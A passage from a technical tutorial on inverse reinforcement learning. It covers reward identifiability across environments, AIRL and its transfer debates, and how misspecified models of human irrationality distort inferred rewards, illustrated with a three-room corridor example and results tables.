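The obvious way to tell the original reward from the shaped one is to watch the same demonstrator, or another with the same reward, in a different environment. In the original corridor, a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with β = 1 presses "stay" 41 percent of the time with either reward. After the rewiring, it presses "stay" 61 percent of the time with the original reward and 12 percent with the shaped one.

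Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. Each environment on its own leaves undetermined only the shaping calculated with its own dynamics and discount factor, so a change to the reward is invisible in both environments only if it counts as shaping in both. In symbols, there must be functions w and w̃ of the state such that, for every state and action,

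w(s) − γ × (expected w of the next state) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (expected w̃ of the next state),

where the right-hand side uses the second environment's dynamics and discount factor. If this equation holds only when w or w̃ is the same in every state, then nothing but constants can be added to the reward unnoticed.

It is hard to see at a glance whether two environments meet this condition, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run before anyone collects data. The equations form a table with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state, one per environment. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the table's rank, the number of independent equations in it, is one less than twice the number of states. The original and rewired corridors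 have three states and a combined rank of 5, which equals 2 × 3 − 1, so these two environments are enough.

Observing the demonstrator under a second discount factor can sometimes replace observing it in a second floor plan. Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, giving their program the demonstrator's exact policy. When the program had only the policy for γ = 0.95, it started from six random points and each time found a reward that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but was not the true one. When it also had the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant every time, apart from small numerical errors.

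Real observers have to estimate policies from a limited number of choices, and small errors in those estimates can grow when the reward is calculated. Cao and colleagues warn that the result is stable only if the equations are well conditioned, meaning that none of them nearly repeats the others. With two discount factors, γ and γ̃, in the same environment, errors in the estimated log-probabilities grow roughly in proportion to 1/(γ − γ̃). This multiplier is about 1.4 for 0.95 and 0.25 but 100 for 0.90 and 0.89, so a slightly different environment can determine the reward in theory and still be almost useless in practice.

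Even a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin based on the table's second-smallest singular value. This value is close to 0 when the equations nearly repeat one another. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the reward is guaranteed to be identifiable if the value is more than 1.8 times the largest error in the transition tables.

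A demonstrator with a deadline chooses differently as time runs out, which can provide some of this variety without a second environment. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these changes in behaviour determine the reward up to a constant, if the observer knows what the final state is worth. In the original corridor, a demonstrator that starts in A meets these conditions with a deadline of three steps.

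### When the reward stays uncertain but transfer works

Some rewards can't be determined no matter how many demonstrators the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever part of the state changes on its own, like the weather or a stock market. A sailor may love or hate windy days but can't change the wind, so this preference never affects the sailor's choices.

The missing information is harmless in this example for the same reason. Rolland and colleagues therefore asked when data from two environments guarantee the right policy in a third, even if the reward stays uncertain. The guarantee holds exactly when watching a demonstrator in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further. A similar rank calculation shows in advance whether this condition is met.

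One test used a grid world with 400 states, in which the wind pushes the agent one extra step. Observing four demonstrators, each with a different distribution of winds, was enough to plan correctly for any other distribution, and further demonstrators added no information. Another test used a model of a company deciding how much to invest. The observer saw behaviour under two levels of random variation in productivity, 0.02 and 0.04, and the inferred reward also gave the right policy at 0.6, 15 times the higher level.

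In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues could also recover the reward exactly by assuming it is a weighted sum of three known quantities: the company's sales, its remaining capital and its investment. This worked because none of the three depends on productivity in a way that the company's choices can't affect. The result is reliable only if these are the right three quantities.

Both teams assume a softmax demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator reveals less about its reward, so an observer usually needs more environments. Sometimes an experimenter can choose only from a fixed collection of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. For this case, Amin and Singh proved that always choosing the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining candidate rewards requires at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan.

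### Learning from mistakes across many tasks

A household robot has to take tasks as they come, rather than having its owner solve a series of designed mazes, and it should avoid acting against the owner's wishes along the way. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies this case. The owner has a hidden reward that stays the same in every task, such as one for courtesy to pedestrians, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car. The robot proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the owner counts a mistake and demonstrates what to do.

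Their program keeps a region of possible rewards, shaped like a stretched ball, and plans with the reward at its centre. A mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a cut through the centre. The program discards the other side and fits the smallest new stretched ball around what remains. When the hidden reward has d unknown numbers, each between −1 and 1, the robot makes at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d ÷ ε)

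mistakes, however awkward the sequence of tasks. For the corridor, with one room's reward fixed at 0 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 76. For an environment with 100 states it is about 164,000, which few owners would tolerate. Amin and colleagues also proved that in the worst case no method can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d, so the limit could be improved but would still grow with the environment.

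The guarantee covers the robot's mistakes and holds even if the robot never finds the true reward. If the owner sets the same task every day, the robot needs only one demonstration to get it right, but it may never learn why the owner behaves as they do. It may then get an unfamiliar task wrong. If the robot can choose the tasks itself, it can find the hidden reward quickly with a search like Amin and Singh's, adjusting the task's own reward instead of the odds of a lottery. About seven demonstrations are enough to find every reward to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

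All of this depends on the owner noticing mistakes. Amin and colleagues argue that a shortfall the owner doesn't notice shouldn't count as one. That is reasonable for a badly made cup of coffee, but less so for harm that takes years to appear.

### Tests before relying on a reward

The most direct test is to freeze the inferred reward, change the environment and train a new policy from scratch. A new policy is needed because one trained alongside the reward may perform well even if the reward is poor, as happened with the almond-pouring robot. In a simulator with a known true reward, the tester can measure how much return the new policy loses. Otherwise, the tester can hold out the demonstrations from one environment while fitting the reward, then check whether the new policy matches them.

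A second test needs no new demonstrations. The analyst fits the reward several times, with different starting points or priors, and computes the STARC distances between the results using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, six rewards fitted to a single policy all matched the behaviour, so only a comparison of this kind would have shown that they differed. Close agreement is less conclusive than disagreement, because the fits may all share a bias, for instance towards small rewards, that has nothing to do with the demonstrator.

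It is therefore better to search for disagreement deliberately. The analyst can take the fitted reward, add shaping calculated for the old environment, and look for the smallest potentials that change the best action in the new one. In the rewired corridor, potentials of just under half the reward for a step in C are enough to make the apprentice press the wrong button. When the slightly slippery floor is dried, the apprentice starts pacing between A and B instead of going to C only if the potentials are about 106 times that reward, assuming rewards depend only on the room and the button. So transferring the reward to the rewired corridor is unsafe without more data, but transferring it to the dried floor is safe unless the demonstrator has very strange preferences.

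The best place to watch the demonstrator is where the two candidate rewards predict the most different behaviour. For the original and shaped rewards, about five button presses in the rewired room A would typically favour the correct reward by 20 to 1, while any number of presses in the old room would leave the odds unchanged. This test requires the demonstrator to know what the buttons now do. If it hasn't noticed the rewiring, it will keep pressing "right" more often than "stay", and the analyst will wrongly conclude that it cares about its habit.

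## Recovering a portable reward with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Observing the demonstrator in a second environment is often impractical. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed a way to recover a transferable reward from a single environment in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a learner against a discriminator, as GAIL does, but structures the discriminator so that the user can extract a reward from it afterwards. To avoid needing a second environment, AIRL assumes that the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state, not the action.

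### A classifier with a reward inside

Finn, Christiano and colleagues had already designed a discriminator that contains a reward, but theirs judged whole paths. When Fu and colleagues tried it, it overfitted and taught the learner little. AIRL judges one step at a time:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) ÷ [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

Here π is the learner's own policy, so the discriminator only has to learn f. As in the whole-path version, the learner's reward is the log-odds that a step came from the demonstrator, which equal f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The learner therefore maximises f plus an entropy bonus, with β = 1.

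Once the learner matches the demonstrator, GAIL's discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and no reward is left in it. In AIRL's, an output of 1/2 requires exp(f) to equal π, so

f(s, a) = log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This difference, called the advantage, measures how an action's value compares with the value of the state, and with soft values it is never above 0. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out that the advantage contains no more information than the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which an observer of a small environment can estimate by counting. Adversarial training is useful when there are too many states to count.

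### Why the advantage doesn't transfer

For the maximum causal entropy demonstrator that wants C, f converges to the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when v is 0 everywhere. The shaped corridor reward is the same quantity for a demonstrator that never makes mistakes.

This f only stores the old policy in another form, so a new learner that maximises it plus the entropy bonus will copy the old choice probabilities in any environment. To see why, suppose that every state has a soft value of 0. Each action's Q-value is then log π, and the soft value of a state is the log of the sum of its action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0, matching the assumption. In the rewired corridor, the learner therefore still presses "stay" in A 41 percent of the time, while the demonstrator presses it 61 percent of the time.

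### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is meant to represent the reward, and h is a potential that accounts for the shaping. The program learns both, and the user keeps only g. Learning h is necessary even if the demonstrator cares only about states, because f must vary with the action to match log π, and g depends only on the state.

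In the corridor, setting g to the true reward and h to the soft values (8.92 in A, 9.32 in B and 10 in C) fits exactly:

| Room | Action | g | γh(next room) − h(room) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| A | right | 0 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| B | left | 0 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| B | right | 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| C | none | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Other pairs of functions might fit equally well, so Fu and colleagues proved a theorem about when they can't. It says that g equals the true reward up to an added constant if

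- the true reward depends on the state alone,
- every action has a certain outcome,
- all the states are linked, and
- training reaches an exact match, with f equal to the advantage.

Two states are linked if an agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z.

The proof is short:

1. By Bellman's equation, the advantage for a move from s to s′ is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). An exact match therefore means that g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) for every possible move.
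2. Write δ for the error in the reward, g − r, and Δ for the error in the potential, h − V. The equation becomes δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0.
3. Compare two moves from the same state, one to x and one to y. Only the last term can differ, so Δ(x) = Δ(y).
4. The links connect all the states, so Δ is the same number c everywhere.
5. Putting c back into the equation gives δ(s) = (1 − γ)c. The reward is therefore wrong by the same amount in every state, which doesn't affect behaviour.

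The corridor meets the linking condition. The agent can go from A to A or B, which links A and B, and from B to A or C, which links A and C. If h is 10 too high in every room, g is 1 too high in every room, so C still earns 1 more than the others.

Removing the "stay" button in A would break the link to B. Every visit to A would then lead to B one step later, so the demonstrator could have a reward of 2 in B and −0.9 × 2 = −1.8 in A and still behave the same way. An observer who inferred this reward, (−1.8, 2, 1) for A, B and C, would discover the mistake only after a change such as a new "stay" button in B. An apprentice using the inferred reward would then stay in B forever, for a return of 20, because going to C would give a return of only 11.

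### Random outcomes

When outcomes are random, two states can be linked by chance alone. For example, a room might have a single lever that sends the agent to one of two other rooms at random. Those two rooms share a predecessor, but the demonstrator never chooses between them and so reveals no preference. Cao and colleagues note that, on some readings, Fu and colleagues' condition would wrongly accept such cases. They show that the demonstrator's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where the choice of action changes the function's expected value at the next step.

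Random transitions also cause a problem for the classifier, because h(s′) depends on the next state while log π depends only on the current state and action. As a result, f often can't match the advantage exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* discusses a 2024 variant that fixes this mismatch by replacing h(s′) with its predicted average, but the reward is still ambiguous unless the dynamics meet the condition.

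### Mazes and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on random problems with 16 states and four actions, in which only one state gave a reward. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, but when g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage. They then drew new dynamics and optimised both learned rewards under them. The state-only reward led to the best possible policy, while the other led to a policy only slightly better than acting at random. The actions had random outcomes, so the theorem for deterministic dynamics doesn't apply. But four actions in each of 16 states give 48 equations for 16 unknown values, which is normally enough to meet Cao and colleagues' condition.

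Two harder tests used simulated bodies with continuous movements. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The demonstrator had to go left round a wall, but in the test the only way round was to the right. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and then Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

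| What the learner used in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-path reward, states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Whole-path reward, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| The true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. Most of the other methods had learned to take the old path, which was now blocked. The ant with the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. No demonstration contained this gait, since the healthy ant ran sideways. But the ant scored only about 41 percent of what an ant trained on the true reward did, so either the inferred reward was imperfect or it was harder to learn from. None of the other methods moved the ant forward.

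The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is the most informative, because it isolates the effect of ignoring actions. Two other design choices may have helped. For the continuous tasks, Fu and colleagues made g a weighted sum of its inputs and used a neural network only for h, which favours simple rewards. They also trained the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) explain why the older behaviour matters. As the learner improves, the discriminator gets worse at judging the poor policies from early in training. A new learner starts with a poor policy, so the final discriminator may give it misleading rewards from the start.

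Fu and colleagues also compared the methods on ordinary imitation, with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment. Here they let f depend on both states and actions, and included the state-only version for comparison.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, states only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
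| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL outperformed GAIL on two tasks and did worse on two, so inferring a reward didn't make imitation worse. However, the state-only restriction reduced performance, halving the score on Half-Cheetah.

### How this fits with the impossibility of guaranteed transfer

These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which rule out guaranteed transfer from one environment when any reward that fits the behaviour is allowed, including rewards that depend on the action or on where it leads. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise notes that knowing a reward up to redistribution between outcomes isn't enough for new environments. AIRL avoids the problem by assuming that the true reward depends only on the current state. The shaped corridor reward assigns different rewards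 to the two buttons in A, so a state-only g can't represent it. The data are no more informative than before, so the conclusion is only as reliable as this assumption.

Fu and colleagues also argued the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Skalse and Abate showed that shaping tied to the transition itself is harmless, so this claim is too strong if the reward may depend on the next state. If the fit is exact, a user could therefore transfer all of f and recalculate h(s′) for the state each action now leads to.

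### When the demonstrator cares about actions

Suppose the demonstrator gets 1 for each step in C but loses 0.5 in effort each time it walks left or right. Staying in A takes no effort. With β = 1, it goes right 55 percent of the time in A and 87 percent in B. One state-only reward, up to a constant, reproduces these percentages exactly: 0 in A, −1.06 in B and 1 in C. The demonstrator can't avoid walking in B, so the inferred reward treats this effort as a penalty for being in B. If someone now locks C and adds a "stay" button in B, a demonstrator in B does best to stay there, but an apprentice trained on the inferred reward walks back to A.

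Nothing in the corridor data would warn the observer. There are only two independent choice probabilities and two differences in value to adjust, so a state-only reward can explain any softmax behaviour. In richer environments the observer can test the assumption. Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only explanation exists exactly when some list of values h satisfies

γ × (expected h after action a − expected h after action b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)

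for every state and every pair of actions. (As before, β = 1.) In the 16-state problems this means 48 equations for 16 unknowns, so most action-dependent rewards would lead to behaviour that no state-only reward can explain. With real data the equations never hold exactly, and Cao and colleagues suggest using the values that come closest. A large remaining error is a sign that the demonstrator cares about its actions or doesn't choose by the assumed softmax rule.

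Rawat and Rust note that economic problems rarely meet the method's assumptions, because people's payoffs usually depend on what they do. A car buyer, for example, pays for the act of buying. Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, at a known cost. With an anchor, the values follow from one equation per state:

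V(s) = r(s, anchor) + γ × (expected V after the anchor) − log π(anchor | s).

The observer can then calculate the reward of every other action, even if outcomes are random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* prefers this approach and calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. But the calculated rewards transfer only if the anchor's reward is correct. If an observer of the corridor assumes a reward of 0 for going right in A and B and for being in C, the calculation returns the shaped reward that failed after the rewiring, with penalties of 0.81 and 1.71 for the other actions.

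Luo and colleagues tried to learn a transferable reward for states and actions without assuming a form for it. Their program compresses the state and the action separately into a code, and trains the code to contain as little information as possible about the next state. The discriminator receives only the code, which makes it hard to hide shaping in the reward. The final reward combines discriminators from throughout training to prevent forgetting. In four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, this reward agreed better with the true reward than the rewards learned by earlier adversarial methods. The method still favours some rewards over others. If a demonstrator likes an action because of where it leads, the code may discard the information that would show this.

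### Disputes about the optimiser and the dynamics

Several later studies found that AIRL imitated poorly or that its rewards didn't transfer well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of this to the algorithm that trains the policy. Soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience and adds its own entropy bonus, made imitation much more efficient, especially with several policy updates per discriminator update. But they argue that it spoils the reward, because the bonus adds a term that depends on the policy and therefore on the old dynamics. They recommend inferring the reward with proximal policy optimisation, which learns from fresh experience, and then training a new policy on it with soft actor-critic.

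Their proof assumes a demonstrator that maximises reward alone and a learner that also gets a bonus for entropy. If both received the same bonus, the extra term would cancel. The proof therefore shows the harm from a mismatch between demonstrator and learner, not a general fault in soft actor-critic. However, AIRL's reward, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus, so an optimiser that adds another counts entropy twice.

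Zhang and colleagues also proposed replacing the linking condition with

rank(P − I) = number of states − 1,

where P is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the demonstrator's policy, and I is the identity matrix. They derive this for discount factors close to 1. To show that linking isn't enough, they describe three states in which the middle one leads to each of the three with probability 1/3 and the other two have no way out. All three are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of 2.

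Whether the reward can be recovered in this example depends on whether the demonstrator can choose the destination, which P doesn't show. If the middle state has three buttons, one for each destination, and the demonstrator presses them equally often, the original proof works and the reward is determined up to a constant. If it has one button with three random outcomes, the demonstrator has no choice to make and reveals nothing. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can separate them. The corridor without the "stay" button in A shows the opposite error. It passes the rank test, but an observer can't determine how much the demonstrator likes B. Cao and colleagues' condition avoids both errors because it compares actions instead of averaging over them.

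In a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) proved that large random environments almost always pass the rank test. They conclude that poor transfer comes from unstable training, not from AIRL's design, and report much better transfer with the same pair of optimisers. That improvement doesn't depend on the rank test. The theorem is less informative about real tasks, because its basic model lets the agent jump from any state to any other, whereas a robot in a maze can reach only nearby positions. Zhang and colleagues obtained similar results when some obstacles were known in advance, but the objection to averaging over actions still applies.

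### Choosing where to watch

Recent work has also returned to observing the demonstrator under several dynamics, which doesn't require a state-only reward. The main obstacle is the effort of collecting demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reduce this effort by choosing which dynamics to request demonstrations under. Their program cycles through the available dynamics until it has a reliable estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations under the dynamics that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. They proved an upper limit on how much data the program needs for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, and the rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics there are to choose from. In their experiments, choosing the dynamics this way greatly reduced the number of demonstrations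 needed.

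## Judging the damage when the behavioural model is wrong

Extra demonstrations help only if the observer is right about how the demonstrator turns its reward into behaviour. Under softmax choice, mistakes are random, and those that lose more reward are rarer. Many human mistakes don't fit this description. People plan only a few steps ahead, overestimate their luck, or give in to the same temptation every day. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how the demonstrator actually chooses.

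### A short-sighted demonstrator

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a walker on a grid with two rewards. The walker looks at most four steps ahead, sees only one reward, and goes to it. A Boltzmann-rational walker would take that path only if the reward it leads to were not much smaller than the other. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore concludes that the walker values the chosen reward highly, even though the walker never considered the other one.

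The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose the demonstrator gets 0.2 for each step in A, nothing in B and 1 in C, but looks only one room ahead. In A it stays, because staying gives 0.2 and moving to B gives nothing. In B it goes to C, because C gives 1 and A gives 0.2.

The observer knows that B earns nothing and assumes a careful Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. For such a demonstrator, staying in A is the best choice only if A's reward is at least 0.9 times C's, and going right from B is best only if C's reward is at least as large as A's. The observer concludes that A is worth between 0.9 and 1 times as much as C, when the true figure is 0.2. The two choices are consistent with each other under the wrong model, so the fit does not reveal the error. An apprentice that relies on the inferred reward stays in A and gets a return of 2 instead of the 8.3 it could have had.

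### Which hurts more, the bias or the wrong model?

It is hard to measure this kind of damage with real people, because the experimenter would have to know what each person wants. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated eight kinds of irrational demonstrator, each with one part of Bellman's equation changed:

| Part changed | Simulated irrationality |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | random errors, as in softmax choice |
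| Dynamics | believing that one has more or less control over chance than one does; optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | treating losses differently from gains, with large amounts counting less than proportionally |
| Adding up rewards | caring mostly about the best moment |
| Discounting | a discount factor that is too low; a fixed planning horizon; hyperbolic discounting |

The demonstrators acted in 20 random environments with 10 states each, on a five-by-five grid of ice, holes and rewards, and in a simulated car merging into another lane. The observer computed a posterior over a list of candidate rewards, which had 64 entries in the random environments.

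Inference usually worked reasonably well when the observer knew the kind and strength of the demonstrator's irrationality. The results were much worse when the observer wrongly assumed that the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, and this mistake affected them far more than the particular irrationality did. Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior, because the wrong model made it confident in the wrong reward.

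The observer didn't need a perfect model. In many cases, knowing the kind of irrationality but not its strength worked much better than assuming softmax choice. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed horizon, also did less harm than assuming softmax choice.

### How a known bias can help

For every irrationality except the distorted view of gains and losses, at least one setting made inference more accurate than it was with a perfectly rational demonstrator. The driving task shows why. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned and had to infer which of four candidate rewards the driver had. These rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Identifying the right one with certainty would have provided ln 4, or about 1.39, nats of information.

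| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Similarity of fitted weights to the true ones (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward was, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned less far ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot.

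In the corridor, an optimal demonstrator leaves A whether the reward there is 0.2 or −0.2, because C is worth so much more. The short-sighted demonstrator stays if the reward is 0.2 and leaves if it is −0.2. An observer who knows about the short-sightedness can therefore tell whether the demonstrator likes A, which the observer could not have learned from optimal behaviour.

Chan and colleagues also proved that in some cases a rational demonstrator reveals nothing about its reward, while a Boltzmann-rational one reveals it completely. In their example, one action is always better than the other and only the size of the advantage is unknown. The observer can infer that size from how often the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses the worse action, if it can measure the rate precisely. These results help only an observer with an accurate model of the bias. Without one, the observer infers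 the wrong reward from the same short-sighted behaviour.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

The simulations cover a few biases in a few environments. Skalse and Abate asked more generally which demonstrators an observer can misjudge and still infer a usable reward. Their weaker standard for a usable reward is that it has the same optimal policies as the true one, and their stricter standard is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

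An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator meets the weaker standard exactly when the real demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. How often it makes each mistake doesn't matter. Suppose a demonstrator that wants C goes right 60 percent of the time in both A and B, no matter how much reward a mistake loses. At β = 1, the observer infers a reward of 0.45 in both B and C and 0 in A, a weak form of "dislikes A". An apprentice with this reward still goes to C, as it should. But the reward ranks some of the other policies wrongly, so it fails the stricter standard. Under that standard, β is the only thing that can be wrong in either softmax model.

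The short-sighted demonstrator fails even the weaker standard, because its usual action in A is not the best one. Some maximum causal entropy demonstrators fail it too. At β = 0.5, one that wants C usually stays in A and turns back from B, so an observer who assumes it is Boltzmann-rational will infer that it likes A best. Mistaking one softmax model for the other can therefore reverse the inferred goal, even though their formulas look similar.

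Skalse and Abate found no simple description of what the maximum causal entropy model tolerates under the weaker standard.

An observer that assumes a perfect demonstrator fails under either standard if the demonstrator makes any mistake. The observer takes the demonstrator's actions to be optimal, so when they aren't, it infers the wrong optimal policy.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong discount factors

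The observer must also know the environment's dynamics and the discount factor γ. Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer is wrong about either, none of the three standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward has even the right optimal policies. Even a slight error in the dynamics or γ rules out any guarantee of a STARC distance below 0.5, which is nearly the distance between "wants C" and a reward of 2 in B and 1 in C.

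The cause is the same hidden, cancelling rewards that make transfer fail. The result applies to any behavioural model whose predictions these rewards don't change, so a more realistic model of human choice may well have the same weakness. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often pick the discount factor γ somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which value an agent used.

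### Small errors in the policy

An observer who estimates a policy by counting will always get it slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that a model is robust to these small errors exactly when rewards that are far apart always lead to clearly different policies. They then proved that no continuous model has this property, which rules out both softmax models. A model is continuous if a tiny change in the reward causes only a tiny change in behaviour.

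Take two Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with β = 1, one with a reward of 0.01 in C and the other with −0.01. The STARC distance between these rewards is 1, but the first goes right from B 50.4 percent of the time and the second 47.8 percent. The observer would need about 2,100 choices in B for the evidence to favour the correct reward by 20 to 1, and a slight habit of going right could easily change which reward the evidence favours.

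### Worst cases and typical cases

These theorems show that no guarantee covers every reward, but they don't show how often inference goes badly wrong. The proof about small errors in the policy relies on demonstrators that hardly care what happens, and Skalse and Abate consider such demonstrators unlikely. To rule them out, the observer has to assume that the demonstrator's preference is strong. Requiring large numbers in the reward isn't enough, because shaping can make those numbers large even when the preference is very weak.

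The results about γ and the dynamics are harder to dismiss, because they hold whatever the true reward is. Knowing that the demonstrator's reward is simple doesn't help if the observer's program may output a complicated one, but the guarantee can hold again if both rewards must come from a restricted set. Suppose the observer knows that rewards depend only on the room and that B earns nothing. An optimal demonstrator then stays in A exactly when A's reward is at least γ times C's. An observer who assumes γ is 0.9 when it is really 0.89 misplaces this threshold by 0.01 times C's reward, which will rarely matter.

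Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies to environments with continuous actions. For any set of recordings, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour differs very little from the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They constructed this demonstrator by changing its behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, and they argue that real biases are unlikely to do this.

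The optimistic result limits the average error in the reward's parameters:

average squared error ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average difference between the true and assumed policies.

The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another, weighted towards the states the demonstrator visits most. The number c is large when behaviour responds strongly to the reward everywhere. The result holds only if c is above zero, which roughly means that once a rising reward has made an option less attractive, a further rise can't make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition.

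The limit can be loose. In the earlier choice between a motorway and a local road, if the weight for motorways could be large enough that 99 percent of drivers take the motorway, c is about 0.01 and the limit on the squared error is about 200 times the error in the model.

Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and used demonstrations from real people. Small errors in the model of human behaviour did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This is consistent with the results of Chan and colleagues, whose biased demonstrators often behaved very differently from the softmax model. Hong and colleagues' finding suggests that improving a model of human behaviour usually makes the inferred reward more accurate, but not that the softmax model is already accurate enough.

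Villin and colleagues also give a reassuring upper limit on the loss when a maximum causal entropy demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective. A policy planned with the inferred reward loses at most about as much as the demonstrator does, plus an error. More demonstrations reduce this error but not the demonstrator's share of the loss.

### False beliefs and temptation

One remedy is to build the bias into the behavioural model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. As *Partial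 Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes, only exponential discounting, which uses a constant γ, rules out such reversals.

A person who discounts hyperbolically may or may not foresee that their preferences will change. In Evans and colleagues' example, Alice doesn't. She sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Neither path is optimal for any fixed preference, because Alice passed up a nearer branch of the doughnut shop and Beth could have reached the café sooner. An observer that assumes softmax choice can only treat both paths as noise.

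Evans and colleagues' program accounts for preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. From one person's three choices, doughnuts twice and the café once, it calculated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as a mistake. The program also allows for ignorance. For example, Beth may have been heading to a noodle shop near her route without knowing that it was closed.

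In one experiment, 120 people saw earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, then rated explanations for paths like these. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. This shows that people find the program's explanations natural, but not that the explanations are right. The figure of 0.59 is also close to even odds, and it rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely.

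### Habits

The softmax model treats each decision as independent, so a demonstrator's past mistakes don't help to predict the next one, even though real people repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is slightly shorter. If the observer knows that the person wants a short walk, the softmax model still predicts route B on the fifth day.

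Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax rule to whole policies instead:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected return of the policy).

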